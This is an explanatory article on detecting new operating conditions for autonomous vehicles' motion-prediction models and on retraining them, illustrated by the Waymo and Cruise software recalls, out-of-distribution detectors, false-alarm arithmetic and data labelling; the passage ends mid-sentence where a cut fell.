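# Retraining an autonomous system's predictive model on new operating conditions, and testing the update before release

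## What the predictive model does, and why it has to be updated

Autonomous vehicles, drones and robots act on forecasts. Before a driverless car brakes or changes lanes, its software estimates where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next several seconds and chooses a path accordingly. These estimates usually come from a predictive model, a component trained on recordings of past situations to forecast what will happen next. It may forecast the motion of other road users, or the effect of the machine's own actions, such as how far a drone will drift when it turns in wind. Eventually the machine encounters a situation that the recordings did not cover. Its developers can collect data from that situation and retrain the model, but the new version may pick up errors from the data or lose abilities the old one had, so they have to test it before release.

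On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. It was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, with part of the pickup sticking out into the travel lane on the right. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, both collisions happened at low relative speed and neither caused injuries. Waymo added in a blog post, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), that neither car had a rider aboard.

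Waymo traced both collisions to its software mispredicting where the towed pickup would go. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned sharply, which held it at an angle and kept it from following the tow truck's path. Waymo reported that all 444 recalled vehicles had the defect, so the second car to come up behind the pickup had the same fault as the first.

The company began installing new software on 20 December and had reached all 444 vehicles by 12 January 2024. Its engineers may have retrained the model, written new rules, or done both, but what they changed is not public. In the filing, Waymo entered the cause as "not reported" and described the remedy only as part of a new software release. In its acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required Waymo to describe the component more fully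 and explain how it had identified the affected vehicles, but did not ask about the cause.

### Where prediction sits

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes traditional driving software as a chain of modules for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) collect raw data. Perception identifies objects in the data and works out their position, size and direction. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning selects the vehicle's own path, and control converts that path into steering and braking. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) explains that the planner uses the forecasts to reject paths that would end in a collision. A car can therefore detect an obstacle correctly and still hit it if the forecast is wrong about where the obstacle will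 be when the car arrives.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a research model at Waymo. The model takes in each road user's position, heading, velocity and bounding-box dimensions over the past five seconds, along with the lines of the road and the recent states of the traffic lights. From these it generates the next 11 seconds of motion for eight road users, one of which can be the autonomous vehicle.

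The same past can lead to more than one future. Abdel Madjid and colleagues use the example of a car nearing a junction in a lane marked for both straight on and left: nothing in its motion so far settles which it will do. So the model has to output several paths, each with a probability. In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025), the planner receives the forecast for a road user at future time step $k$ in this form:

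$$p_k=\sum_{m}\pi_m\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_{k,m},\Sigma_{k,m})$$

Each $m$ is one candidate path, such as "straight on" or "left". The weight $\pi_m$ is the probability of that path, and the weights add up to one. $\mu_{k,m}$ is the position, heading and speed at step $k$ on that path, and $\Sigma_{k,m}$ is the spread around those values. For the car at the junction, a model might assign 0.7 to straight on and 0.3 to left, and a cautious planner would leave room for both.

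Newer systems separate prediction from planning less cleanly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single "World Decoder" that both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates paths for the vehicle, with a separate onboard layer to check those paths. In modular systems, engineers can replace the algorithm in one module without much change to the rest, which Kapse counts as an advantage. But where one network does both jobs, retraining it to forecast towed vehicles better could also change how the car itself drives, and a test of the forecasts alone would miss that.

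### Why a model can be confidently wrong

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it assigns high probability to what road users in the recordings did next. Baniodeh and colleagues divide future motion into short steps drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The penalty for each step is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the motion that followed. This penalty is close to zero when $p$ is near one and becomes large as $p$ approaches zero.

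All of the pressure comes from situations that are in the data. For a situation that is not, the model still produces a forecast, by extension from whatever its parameters encode about other cases, and the weights $\pi_m$ still add up to one. It could in principle respond to a strange scene by sharing the probability among many paths and widening the spread of each. Nothing in the training enforces this. Take a pickup that points one way and travels another for several seconds on end. If nearly every vehicle in the recordings moves roughly where its wheels and body point, a model may put most of its probability on a path that follows the body. (This is an illustration. Waymo has not published the paths that its software predicted in Phoenix.)

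More data helps, up to a point. The dataset that Baniodeh and colleagues used holds 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, sampled for variety and including construction zones and emergency vehicles. They also found that, for the same computing budget, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best motion forecasting model. They suspect this is partly because driving models need more data to capture the less common kinds of driving. But rare cases stay rare even in a large dataset. Waymo, for example, described the chance of meeting a vehicle towed like the one in Phoenix as "exceptionally low".

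Researchers outside the company report the same weakness. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, call performance outside the training data a significant challenge for learned predictors and attribute this to data that are scarce, unbalanced and too uniform. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports that most current methods cannot identify when their predictions become unreliable. Both papers propose a remedy, which gives the researchers some reason to emphasize the problem, but the two Phoenix collisions are broadly consistent with their findings.

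### Contexts and permitted conditions

An operational context is a kind of situation that the system works in. It includes the place, weather, road type, other actors and task, and place can matter least of these. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, using a very simple predictor which assumes that every road user keeps its current velocity. The predictor's error was nearly the same in both cities: 90 per cent of cases had an error below 23.9 metres in one and 23.7 metres in the other. The error of such a predictor depends on how vehicles move, whatever the city, so the paper also tested a harder shift, from straight driving to turning. Learned models may transfer less well between cities, because a model fitted to Boston traffic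 might learn local driving patterns, which a constant-velocity rule does not include. Manas and colleagues treat a change of location as one of their challenging tests.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the system has permission to operate. Waymo's ODD for California, in the version that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025, is a written statement with a map. An ODD is written in broad terms, so it includes many operational contexts that nobody listed. The Phoenix collisions happened on an ordinary street during Waymo's normal operations. Permission to drive somewhere does not show that the training data cover everything that happens there. Later Waymo recalls over flooded lanes (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)) and freeway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)) also suggest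 this.

A new context can also look ordinary. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which covered 300 vehicles, three things had to coincide: the software first registered both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front one, and within a few seconds the bus slowed down close to the car. The software had classed the bus as a jointed vehicle whose rear follows its front. It kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward, and gave that prediction priority over the visible slowing of the rear. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to the company's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Cruise's cars encountered such buses every day and had driven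 over a million driverless miles without a collision of this kind.

According to the Cruise filing, an update released on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, introduced the aspect of the software that caused the error. The Waymo filing contains no such detail. Cruise did not disclose whether that aspect was a learned model or hand-written code, or which of the two the fix changed. Cruise built, tested and installed the fix within two days. That left little time to gather bus examples and retrain on them, so the fix was perhaps a narrower change, but neither of Cruise's documents settles the question.

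An update can do harm as well as good, so developers need to distinguish two versions of the model. The deployed model is the one now in service, and the candidate model is the updated version that has not yet replaced it. The candidate must handle towed pickups correctly and still handle the many other situations that the deployed model already handles.

### Retrain, learn on the road, or stay away

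When a fleet encounters a context that its model handles badly, developers can retrain the model incrementally. They update the deployed model with newly collected data, usually offline and in batches, while the vehicles keep running the old version. A major advantage is that people can test the updated model and reject it before the vehicles use it, but this delays the update. In Phoenix, the first vehicles received the new software nine days after the collisions, and the last received it after 32 days.

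A system that learns during operation closes the gap by changing its model's parameters itself, without an offline release. Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Adaptation of DNN Classifiers using Elastic Weight Consolidation*, argue for this approach because taking machines out of service to retrain them becomes uneconomic as their number grows. They want a system to adapt from a handful of new observations, or even one. Their paper also contains the main reasons for caution. Retraining on so little data can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on what the model had learned before. Each change would require a new safety assessment, which they concede can be impractical in the field. The method also needs correct labels for the new observations, which they assume are available. Their experiments used images of handwritten digits with added noise, which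 are very different from traffic scenes.

The argument from cost seems weaker for a connected fleet. Waymo replaced the software in 444 cars in just over three weeks and reported no interruption to its ride service. The argument would be stronger for machines that are out of contact for long periods, or that each work in different surroundings.

The remaining option is to forbid the context, by narrowing the ODD or by having the vehicle stop or turn away. This can be quick, and for some contexts it is easy. An operator can withdraw cars from a district or suspend service when dense fog is forecast. But an operator can't map in advance where a car will meet a pickup on a tow truck. To avoid it, the car would have to recognise that it had met something outside its competence, which current predictors do poorly. A ban also reduces service, and a car stopped in a live lane is itself a hazard.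 Operators can combine the responses by keeping a restriction in force until a retrained model is ready.

### Three uses of data

Developers who retrain a model need three sets of data. The model learns from the training data. They use the validation data to compare settings and decide when to stop training. (Engineers also use "validation" to mean checking a whole vehicle.) Developers keep the test data out of both steps to get an unbiased estimate of performance on new examples. Recordings are hard to separate this way because neighbouring examples are nearly identical. Baniodeh and colleagues, for example, drew 541 million training examples from 59.8 million half-minute segments, about nine from each, by sliding a window forward 1.5 seconds at a time. If one of these examples is in the training data and its neighbour is in the test data, the test measures how well the model remembers its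 training data.

Ghobrial and colleagues follow the usual definition of training and test data as random samples from the same distribution, which represents the expected operating environment. A good test score therefore supports a claim about that environment only. If the expected environment contains no pickups towed askew, the test won't contain any either, and the model would have scored just as well on the morning of 11 December.

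### The order of an update

Waymo outlines its retraining cycle in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Automated systems and rider feedback flag events worth attention. Staff and tools then extract the relevant data, label it largely by machine, retrain the models, and check the result in simulation and against a safety framework. According to the 2025 account of the cycle, Waymo also generates improved alternative behaviours from the flagged events and trains on those, so the model does not simply copy the car's mistakes. For safety-relevant software updates, the final check involves twelve acceptance criteria and an internal Safety Board, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). All three posts are the company's descriptions of its own process, and none reports how many candidates fail.

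With the steps that Waymo's outline compresses written out, an update runs in this order:

1. The system or its operators detect that it has met a context the deployed model handles badly.
2. Developers collect data from that context and vet them, checking origin, labels, content and balance.
3. They retrain, mixing old data with new or otherwise protecting earlier abilities, and obtain a candidate model.
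4. They test the candidate on the new context in simulation, where its errors can have consequences without hurting anyone.
5. They compare it with the deployed model on the contexts that already worked, and look for cases that the old version passes and the new one fails.
6. Whoever has the authority to refuse the update, inside the company or at a regulator, decides whether the evidence is good enough.
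7. The operator installs the candidate in a small part of the fleet, watches the results, and either widens the release or goes back to the deployed model.

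## How a system detects that it has met a new context

An update begins when an operator learns that the deployed model handles some situation badly. Software can help by comparing what the vehicle encounters with the training data and raising an alarm when the two differ too much. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

A scene can be out of distribution and still inside the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car developed for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never have learned that sign. A check on the car's location would catch the Chinese sign but miss the rare European one.

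### Four kinds of strange scene

A robotaxi fleet that moves to a city with trams has met a new context if none of its recordings contain a tram. Snow in a city that gets two days of it a year is a rare but known context. The training data contain some examples, and developers have to ask whether there are enough. If cyclists in a city slowly switch to faster electric bicycles, the change is gradual drift. Each day looks much like the day before, but the model underestimates how far cyclists will travel by a little more every month. A mattress sliding off a van in front of a robotaxi is a single odd case, and retraining on it gains little if nothing like it happens again.

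The response should also depend on the kind of change. Stocco and Tonella, in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that short-term changes should not cause many false alarms or frequent retraining, while a permanent change should trigger an update as soon as possible. Their argument concerns updates to the monitor that raises the alarms, but the same reasoning applies to the predictive model. Brower-Sinning, in *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, treats general drift and the appearance of new classes of data as separate triggers for retraining. She objects to pipelines that only refit the old model to new data, because refitting does not identify why the model was doing badly.

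A single reading from one car isn't enough to distinguish a one-off event, such as a mattress on the road, from a new operating condition, such as the first tram the car encounters, because both look strange. To tell them apart, developers need to know whether the scene recurs, whether the change lasts, and whether the stored training data contain anything like it.

### Distance from the training data

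As a neural network processes a scene, it turns the scene into a list of numbers, called features, from which its last layer computes the output. A distance detector takes these features as its input. Developers first run the training data through the network and record where the features fall, usually in several clusters. For a new scene $x$ with features $z$, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster:

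$$d(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the centre of cluster $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by the spread gives a deviation more weight on a feature that normally varies little. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 units from the centre adds $5^2/1^2=25$ to the score on the first feature but only $5^2/10^2=0.25$ on the second. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

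The method fails when the network gives new and familiar inputs the same features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC, the usual measure in this field, is the probability that a randomly chosen new case is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

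Irrelevant features also make new images harder to detect. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated new images from old, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the new images to pick those directions, and directions that worked for one set of new images made detection worse on others.

### Disagreement among an ensemble

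Developers can also train several copies of the predictive model, each from a different random start, and compare their forecasts. On familiar scenes the copies should agree, because the data constrained all of them. Elsewhere they may diverge. The usual measure takes the entropy (the uncertainty, in bits) of the averaged forecast and subtracts the average entropy of the individual forecasts:

$$I=H\!\left(\tfrac1K\sum_{k}p_k\right)-\tfrac1K\sum_{k}H(p_k)$$

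Suppose two copies of the model forecast whether a car will go straight on or turn left. If both give each path a probability of 0.5, the averaged forecast and each copy's forecast all have an entropy of 1 bit, so $I=0$. The scene is ambiguous, but the copies give the same forecast. If one copy gives "straight on" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the averaged forecast still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each copy's forecast has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so $I=0.53$. The detector can therefore use $I$ to distinguish an ordinary junction from a scene for which the training data did not determine the forecast.

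Running several models takes time. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that a deep ensemble took 38.7 milliseconds, while their own single-model detector took 5.1. A more serious problem is that the models converge on the same answers as the training set grows, even for inputs the training data don't cover. Li and colleagues tested a related method that places a probability distribution over the last layer's parameters, and found that it became worse at spotting new inputs as they added familiar ones. This is a concern for robotaxi companies, which train on very large datasets.

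### Why confident errors escape

Many detectors raise an alarm when the model's output spreads probability widely, which indicates uncertainty. They need little computation and work on any model, but they miss every case where the model assigns high probability to a wrong prediction. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot common to all methods that use only a classifier's outputs.

The blind spot arises because a classifier is not trained to judge whether an input belongs to any of the classes it knows. It learns features that separate those classes, and its uncertainty is about which of them to choose. A model that separates cats from dogs may label an aeroplane as one or the other with high confidence if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes the two. Across 14 image models, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that detectors accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. At that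 threshold, detectors based on output confidence accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of the new images.

The same thing could happen in a motion forecaster. If no ordinary forecast depends on whether one vehicle is pulling another, the network may give a towed pickup nearly the same features as any other pickup. Those features would then be close to the training data, and the forecast would show little uncertainty. An ensemble might not help, because every copy learned from the same recordings. This is an extrapolation, since Li and colleagues worked with image and text classifiers, but it fits the "silent failures" described in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), in which accuracy collapses while the forecast paths stay plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise.

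One proposed remedy is to train the model with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues found that this works only when the examples in that class resemble the inputs the model later receives. They cite autonomous driving as a field where each new thing is different.

### Prediction error once the outcome is known

A forecaster has an advantage over an image classifier here because the system can observe the right answer a few seconds later, without anyone having to label it. The detector computes how improbable the road user's actual position was under the stored forecast. The simplest score is $-\log p$, the training penalty from the previous section.

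Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, found this score inconvenient. It is above zero even when the most likely outcome happens, and for continuous positions it depends on how finely one divides the road. The three researchers, all at Waymo, proposed a score they call Residual Information:

$$r(x)=\log\frac{\max_{x'}p(x')}{p(x)}$$

If a model predicts a 0.7 chance that a car will go straight on and a 0.3 chance that it will turn left, going straight on scores 0 and turning left scores $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. If the model gives the most likely path a probability of 0.95 and the road user takes a path with a probability of 0.01, the score is 4.6. Confident errors therefore score highest, and these are the errors that the other detectors miss. The researchers applied the score to two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that braked hard during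 a right turn. They offered these as a proof of concept and gave no detection rates.

The drawback is that the vehicle may already have acted on the forecast by the time the error is visible. This delay matters less for retraining than for braking, because developers have time to work through the logs.

Surprise also doesn't always indicate a new context. A driver who brakes for no reason is surprising even in a familiar city. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) ranked 1,322 recorded scenarios by a related score, based on how well a model predicted a compressed description of the next 2.5 seconds. The top nine showed difficult scenes that a city fleet encounters every day, with crowded intersections, turning vehicles and crossing pedestrians.

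De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) tried to remove the delay in *Forecasting the Past*. Their detector splits the motion the car has already observed into two parts and forecasts the second from the first, so it can check the forecast immediately. It then computes a gradient, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit what happened. The detector treats a large gradient as a sign of novelty.

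The researchers tested the detector on Shifts, a public dataset with 388,406 training sequences and 36,804 test sequences. The test data include two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow. The detector reached an AUROC of 71.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 for a method that models the density of the network's features and between 50.9 and 52.8 for the baselines supplied with the dataset. Surprisingly, using the size of the short forecast's error as the score gave only 51.0 per cent, barely better than guessing whether the city or weather was new.

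An AUROC of 71 per cent still means that in about 29 of 100 random pairs of one new and one familiar scene, the method rates the familiar scene as stranger. The method was also less stable on a second dataset, Argoverse, from which the researchers had removed certain manoeuvres before training. New cases often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones, although the method depends on their producing larger ones. The researchers suspect that training had not converged properly. A developer would have to check whether new cases produce larger gradients in each new model before trusting an alarm.

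### A running test for drift

Drift calls for a test that adds up weak evidence. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is the standard one, and *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) proposes it for forecast errors. After each error $e_t$, it updates a running total:

$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

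Here $f$ is the distribution of errors in normal operation and $g$ the distribution after a change. Errors that fit $g$ better push the total up, errors that fit $f$ better pull it down, and it never falls below zero. Suppose that errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre, around a mean of 1 metre before the change and 2 metres after it. The logarithm then simplifies to $e_t-1.5$. With an alarm threshold of 2.5, a short series runs like this:

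| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (m) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Error − 1.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 1.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Total $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | **3.0** |

The largest error, at step 3, causes no alarm because normal errors follow it. From step 6, the errors are smaller than that one but all above 1.5 metres, and the total crosses the threshold at step 9. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but delay detection longer.

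In real driving, prediction errors don't follow a single distribution, even under normal conditions. On a trip from a busy city centre to an airport, errors are high downtown and fall on the motorway, although nothing new has happened. Guo and Su found a low-error mode and a high-error mode in three public driving datasets, with the high-error mode accounting for 5.9 to 42.3 per cent of cases. Their 2025 detector estimates which mode the car is in and applies a separate threshold to each. With one forecasting model, it reached an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.87 for a CUSUM with a single distribution. That result assumes that $g$ is known in advance. In a further test without this knowledge, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895 and the average delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps.

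Guo and Su's 2026 detector no longer requires $g$ to be known. It compares blocks of consecutive errors with a reference from normal driving. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the shifted cases, it raised false alarms on 24 per cent of normal cases from highways, 31 per cent from mixed city traffic and 39 per cent from dense traffic in Beijing. The best competing method had false alarm rates of 36, 43 and 51 per cent. In both papers, the researchers created the shifts artificially by altering recorded paths. In the 2026 paper, they moved the paths by half a metre on average, which raised the forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. This method gives each change an exact starting time, but entering a new city differs from a half-metre displacement, and the much lower scores on Shifts suggest that natural changes are harder to detect.

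### Takeovers, calls for help and incidents

People notice problems that scores don't measure. A safety driver takes over, a stopped car calls a remote operator for advice, a rider complains, or two vehicles collide. Operators can log each event with its place, time and software version, and compute rates per mile. Clusters matter more than single events. If safety drivers normally take over once in 10,000 miles, three or more takeovers in 1,000 miles on one street would happen by chance in about one of every 6,500 such 1,000-mile samples. Such a cluster is worth investigating, but an operator that watches 6,500 streets should expect about one by chance.

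These signals also have gaps. Drivers take over out of caution or discomfort as well as need, so the takeover rate depends partly on the driver. A driverless car has nobody to take over. It may request help when its software detects a problem, but an error made with high confidence doesn't trigger a request. Incidents are hard to miss, but they reveal the problem only after harm has occurred, as in Phoenix.

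### Most alarms are false

New contexts are rare, and this makes even a very good detector hard to use. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is new, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of new scenes and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of familiar ones. In a million scenes:

- 100 are new, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94 per cent. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 336 hours to find 95 new scenes, roughly three and a half hours for each. They would also see more than a hundred false alarms for every real one, which makes it tempting to dismiss the real one too. The assumed 1 per cent is generous. With the 24 per cent that Guo and Su measured on highways, the same million scenes would produce about 240,000 false alarms. (They scored sequences of errors, so the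 comparison is rough.)

Raising the detector's threshold produces fewer alarms but misses more new scenes. Stocco and Tonella propose retraining the detector on its false alarms. If it raises an alarm while the car is driving well, their system treats the scene as a false alarm and adds it to the detector's training data. In a driving simulator, this cut false alarms by a large margin without reducing the detection of failures. The method's weakness is how it judges whether the car is driving well. One measure is how far the car strays from its intended line. Another is the driving model's uncertainty. If the model makes an error with low uncertainty, the system could train the detector not to raise an alarm in that situation.

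A second check helps most if its errors are independent of the first's. Another detector with the same 95 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-alarm rate, applied only to the flagged scenes, would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half would be real. Two detectors that use the same network's features won't be independent, so the gain would be smaller. Pairing a feature distance with the later prediction error, or with reports from people, seems more promising. Reviewers can also group similar alarms and check a few from each group, which saves time and shows whether a strange scene recurs. They still have to choose which of the flagged data to train on.

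The five new scenes that the detector missed are harder to find. Reviewers who checked 10,000 unflagged scenes at random would expect to find one new scene in every 20 such reviews. An operator therefore can't measure its detector's miss rate by sampling ordinary traffic. It can test the detector by inserting scenes known to be new, but this measures only how well the detector catches the kinds of novelty that somebody thought to include.

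## Selecting and vetting new data, and what unvetted data can do

A confirmed alarm gives developers one example of a new context, which is too little to retrain on. If a car encounters a pickup towed at an angle, they need recordings of many towed vehicles, on different streets and behind different trucks. The fleet's logs may already contain dozens that nobody noticed because nothing went wrong. Developers have to find these scenes, remove redundant copies, and label and check the rest. Mistakes at any of these steps matter because training fits the model to false examples as closely as to true ones.

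### Searching the logs

A single vehicle can record terabytes of data an hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026), a paper on searching driving logs with written descriptions. Most of this is routine driving, and people can't watch it all. Developers can narrow it down with a rule, such as "a vehicle whose direction of travel differs from its heading by more than 20 degrees for three seconds". They can also search with a written description, using a model that links text to images. Or they can retrieve the stored scenes whose features are closest to those of the flagged scene.

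*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for one such search at Waymo. The researchers applied rules and a model that processes both images and text to 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, and kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers then discarded about 70 per cent of that as ordinary driving, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 per cent of the original logs. The researchers were building a public research dataset, so Waymo may search differently for its own training data.

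These figures give the share of hits that were useful, but not the number of rare scenes the search missed. The rules relied on labels that Waymo's software had produced automatically, including detected objects, their tracks and their predicted motion. If the software had registered a tow truck and the pickup it was towing as one long lorry, a rule about towed vehicles would not have found them. Scenes that the software mislabels are therefore the hardest to find this way, and they are the ones most needed for an update. Xu and colleagues partly got around this by adding scenes picked by hand and scenes found by using Google's Gemini model to look for unusual objects.

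Developers can also rank scenes by how rare their contents are. For *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), researchers used a language model to extract the elements of each scene from its written description, and gave each element an inverse document frequency. In its usual form this is

$$\mathrm{IDF}(e)=\ln\frac{N}{n_e}$$

where $N$ is the number of scenes and $n_e$ the number that contain element $e$. In 100,000 scenes, an element that appears in 50,000 scores 0.7 and one that appears in 10 scores 9.2. The researchers ranked the scenes, checked them by hand and kept 1,000. An element that no description mentions gets no score, however rare it is.

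Active learning is an alternative in which developers label the examples they expect the model to learn most from. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025), which describes an open-source pipeline for this kind of work, notes that such methods mainly cut labelling costs and struggle to find rare cases. Large developers still have trouble selecting data too. In *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026), the company's head of machine-learning platform, listed "identifying the most valuable data" among its key challenges.

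### Many copies of one event

Suppose a car waits behind a tow truck for ten minutes. With a new training example every 1.5 seconds, as in the Waymo forecasting dataset, the wait produces about 400 examples. Twenty brief encounters with other tow trucks, at ten examples each, produce 200. Unless someone thins out the examples from the wait, they make up two-thirds of the batch, and the model learns mostly about that one scene.

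Developers can keep a few examples from each event and discard the rest. To find near-duplicate images, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes perceptual hashes, short codes that are nearly the same for images that look alike. To find near-duplicate motion, developers can compare the paths directly. Scenes from twenty different tow trucks may also look alike, but developers should keep them because they show how much the behaviour varies and how common it is.

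The examples that pass vetting still need to be split into training and test sets, and splitting them by event isn't always enough. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm cite research on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test recordings often cover the same streets. Models that draw road maps from sensor data scored much lower when the researchers tested them on streets absent from training. A forecaster may likewise look better than it is if it is tested on the street where its developers collected the tow-truck examples used to train it.

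### Labels from people and from larger models

A motion forecaster's labels are the recorded paths of road users. To extract these paths from the logs, software has to detect each road user and track it from frame to frame. Developers can do this offline with a larger model, which has more time and can also use later frames. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that these models also make errors, and that people are slow to find them because the errors are unpredictable.

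NVIDIA has published a detailed account of its labelling in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model in that paper plans a car's path for the next six seconds and writes a short reason for it. Its labels therefore record why the car in the log did what it did, for example that it slowed for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The process has five steps:

1. Rules pick out 20-second clips in which the car made a clear driving decision. NVIDIA sorts these into 16 kinds of scenario, such as a cut-in or a bypass of construction objects, and balances the number of clips in each.
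2. Annotators mark the moment of decision, usually half a second before the car began to react.
3. They list what could have caused the decision from only the two seconds before that moment. Then they watch the next six seconds, discard the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe, and write down the decision and its reason.
4. A different annotator checks every label. Experienced auditors check another 10 to 20 per cent, chosen according to how well each annotator has performed.
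5. Large general-purpose models such as GPT-5 label further clips in a similar way. NVIDIA puts the share of labels that people need to verify at about 10 per cent.

Without the split in the third step, an annotator would see the whole clip and might attribute braking to a cyclist who appeared only afterwards. A model trained on that label would learn to give reasons that it can't yet observe. NVIDIA's researchers found such errors in earlier public datasets, and reported that their structured labels scored 132.8 per cent higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

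GPT-5 graded the labels. The researchers checked its grading by turning it into true-or-false questions on about 2,000 examples, and found that GPT-5 agreed with human graders 92 per cent of the time. That is good enough to compare two labelling methods, but it is weaker evidence that any particular label is right. GPT-5 also wrote labels, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the writing and the grading, and would go unnoticed outside the sample that people graded. The researchers reply that labels needn't be perfect to be useful, and they found that models trained on the automatic labels performed better than models trained without them.

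*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes an earlier process in which people cut the recordings into manoeuvres by hand, and the best labellers were promoted to check the others' work. Automatic labelling lets developers use far more data, but people then have to decide which labels to trust instead of making them.

### Wrong labels

A model that minimises $-\log p$ over many examples gives each outcome a probability close to its frequency in the labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the model gives roughly that share of the probability to wrong outcomes.

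Bad tracks therefore distort the forecast more when the batch is small. Fifty bad tracks among 10,000 ordinary pickups move the forecast by half a percentage point, while ten among 40 towed pickups move it by 25 points. A new context has few examples, and their labels are also more likely to be wrong because the labelling software hasn't learned the context either. NVIDIA's argument that imperfect labels are good enough is based on large-scale training across many kinds of scene, and seems less reliable for a batch of 40.

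Random errors in the data mostly make the forecast less certain, but consistent errors move it to the wrong place. NVIDIA, for example, removes noise from the recorded path of its own car by fitting the path to a simple motion model in which a vehicle travels the way it points. This is reasonable for a car under its own power, but using the same model to clean up the track of a towed pickup would erase the sideways travel that developers had collected the data to teach.

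### A skewed sample

Developers often learn of a new context through crashes and near misses, so these are the first recordings they collect. A batch made only of crashes gives the model a false idea of how often crashes happen. Suppose that drivers at a certain kind of merge cut in 2 per cent of the time, and that a scene with a cut-in is 50 times likelier to enter the batch than one without. If $p$ is the true probability and $k$ this ratio, the model learns $p'$, where

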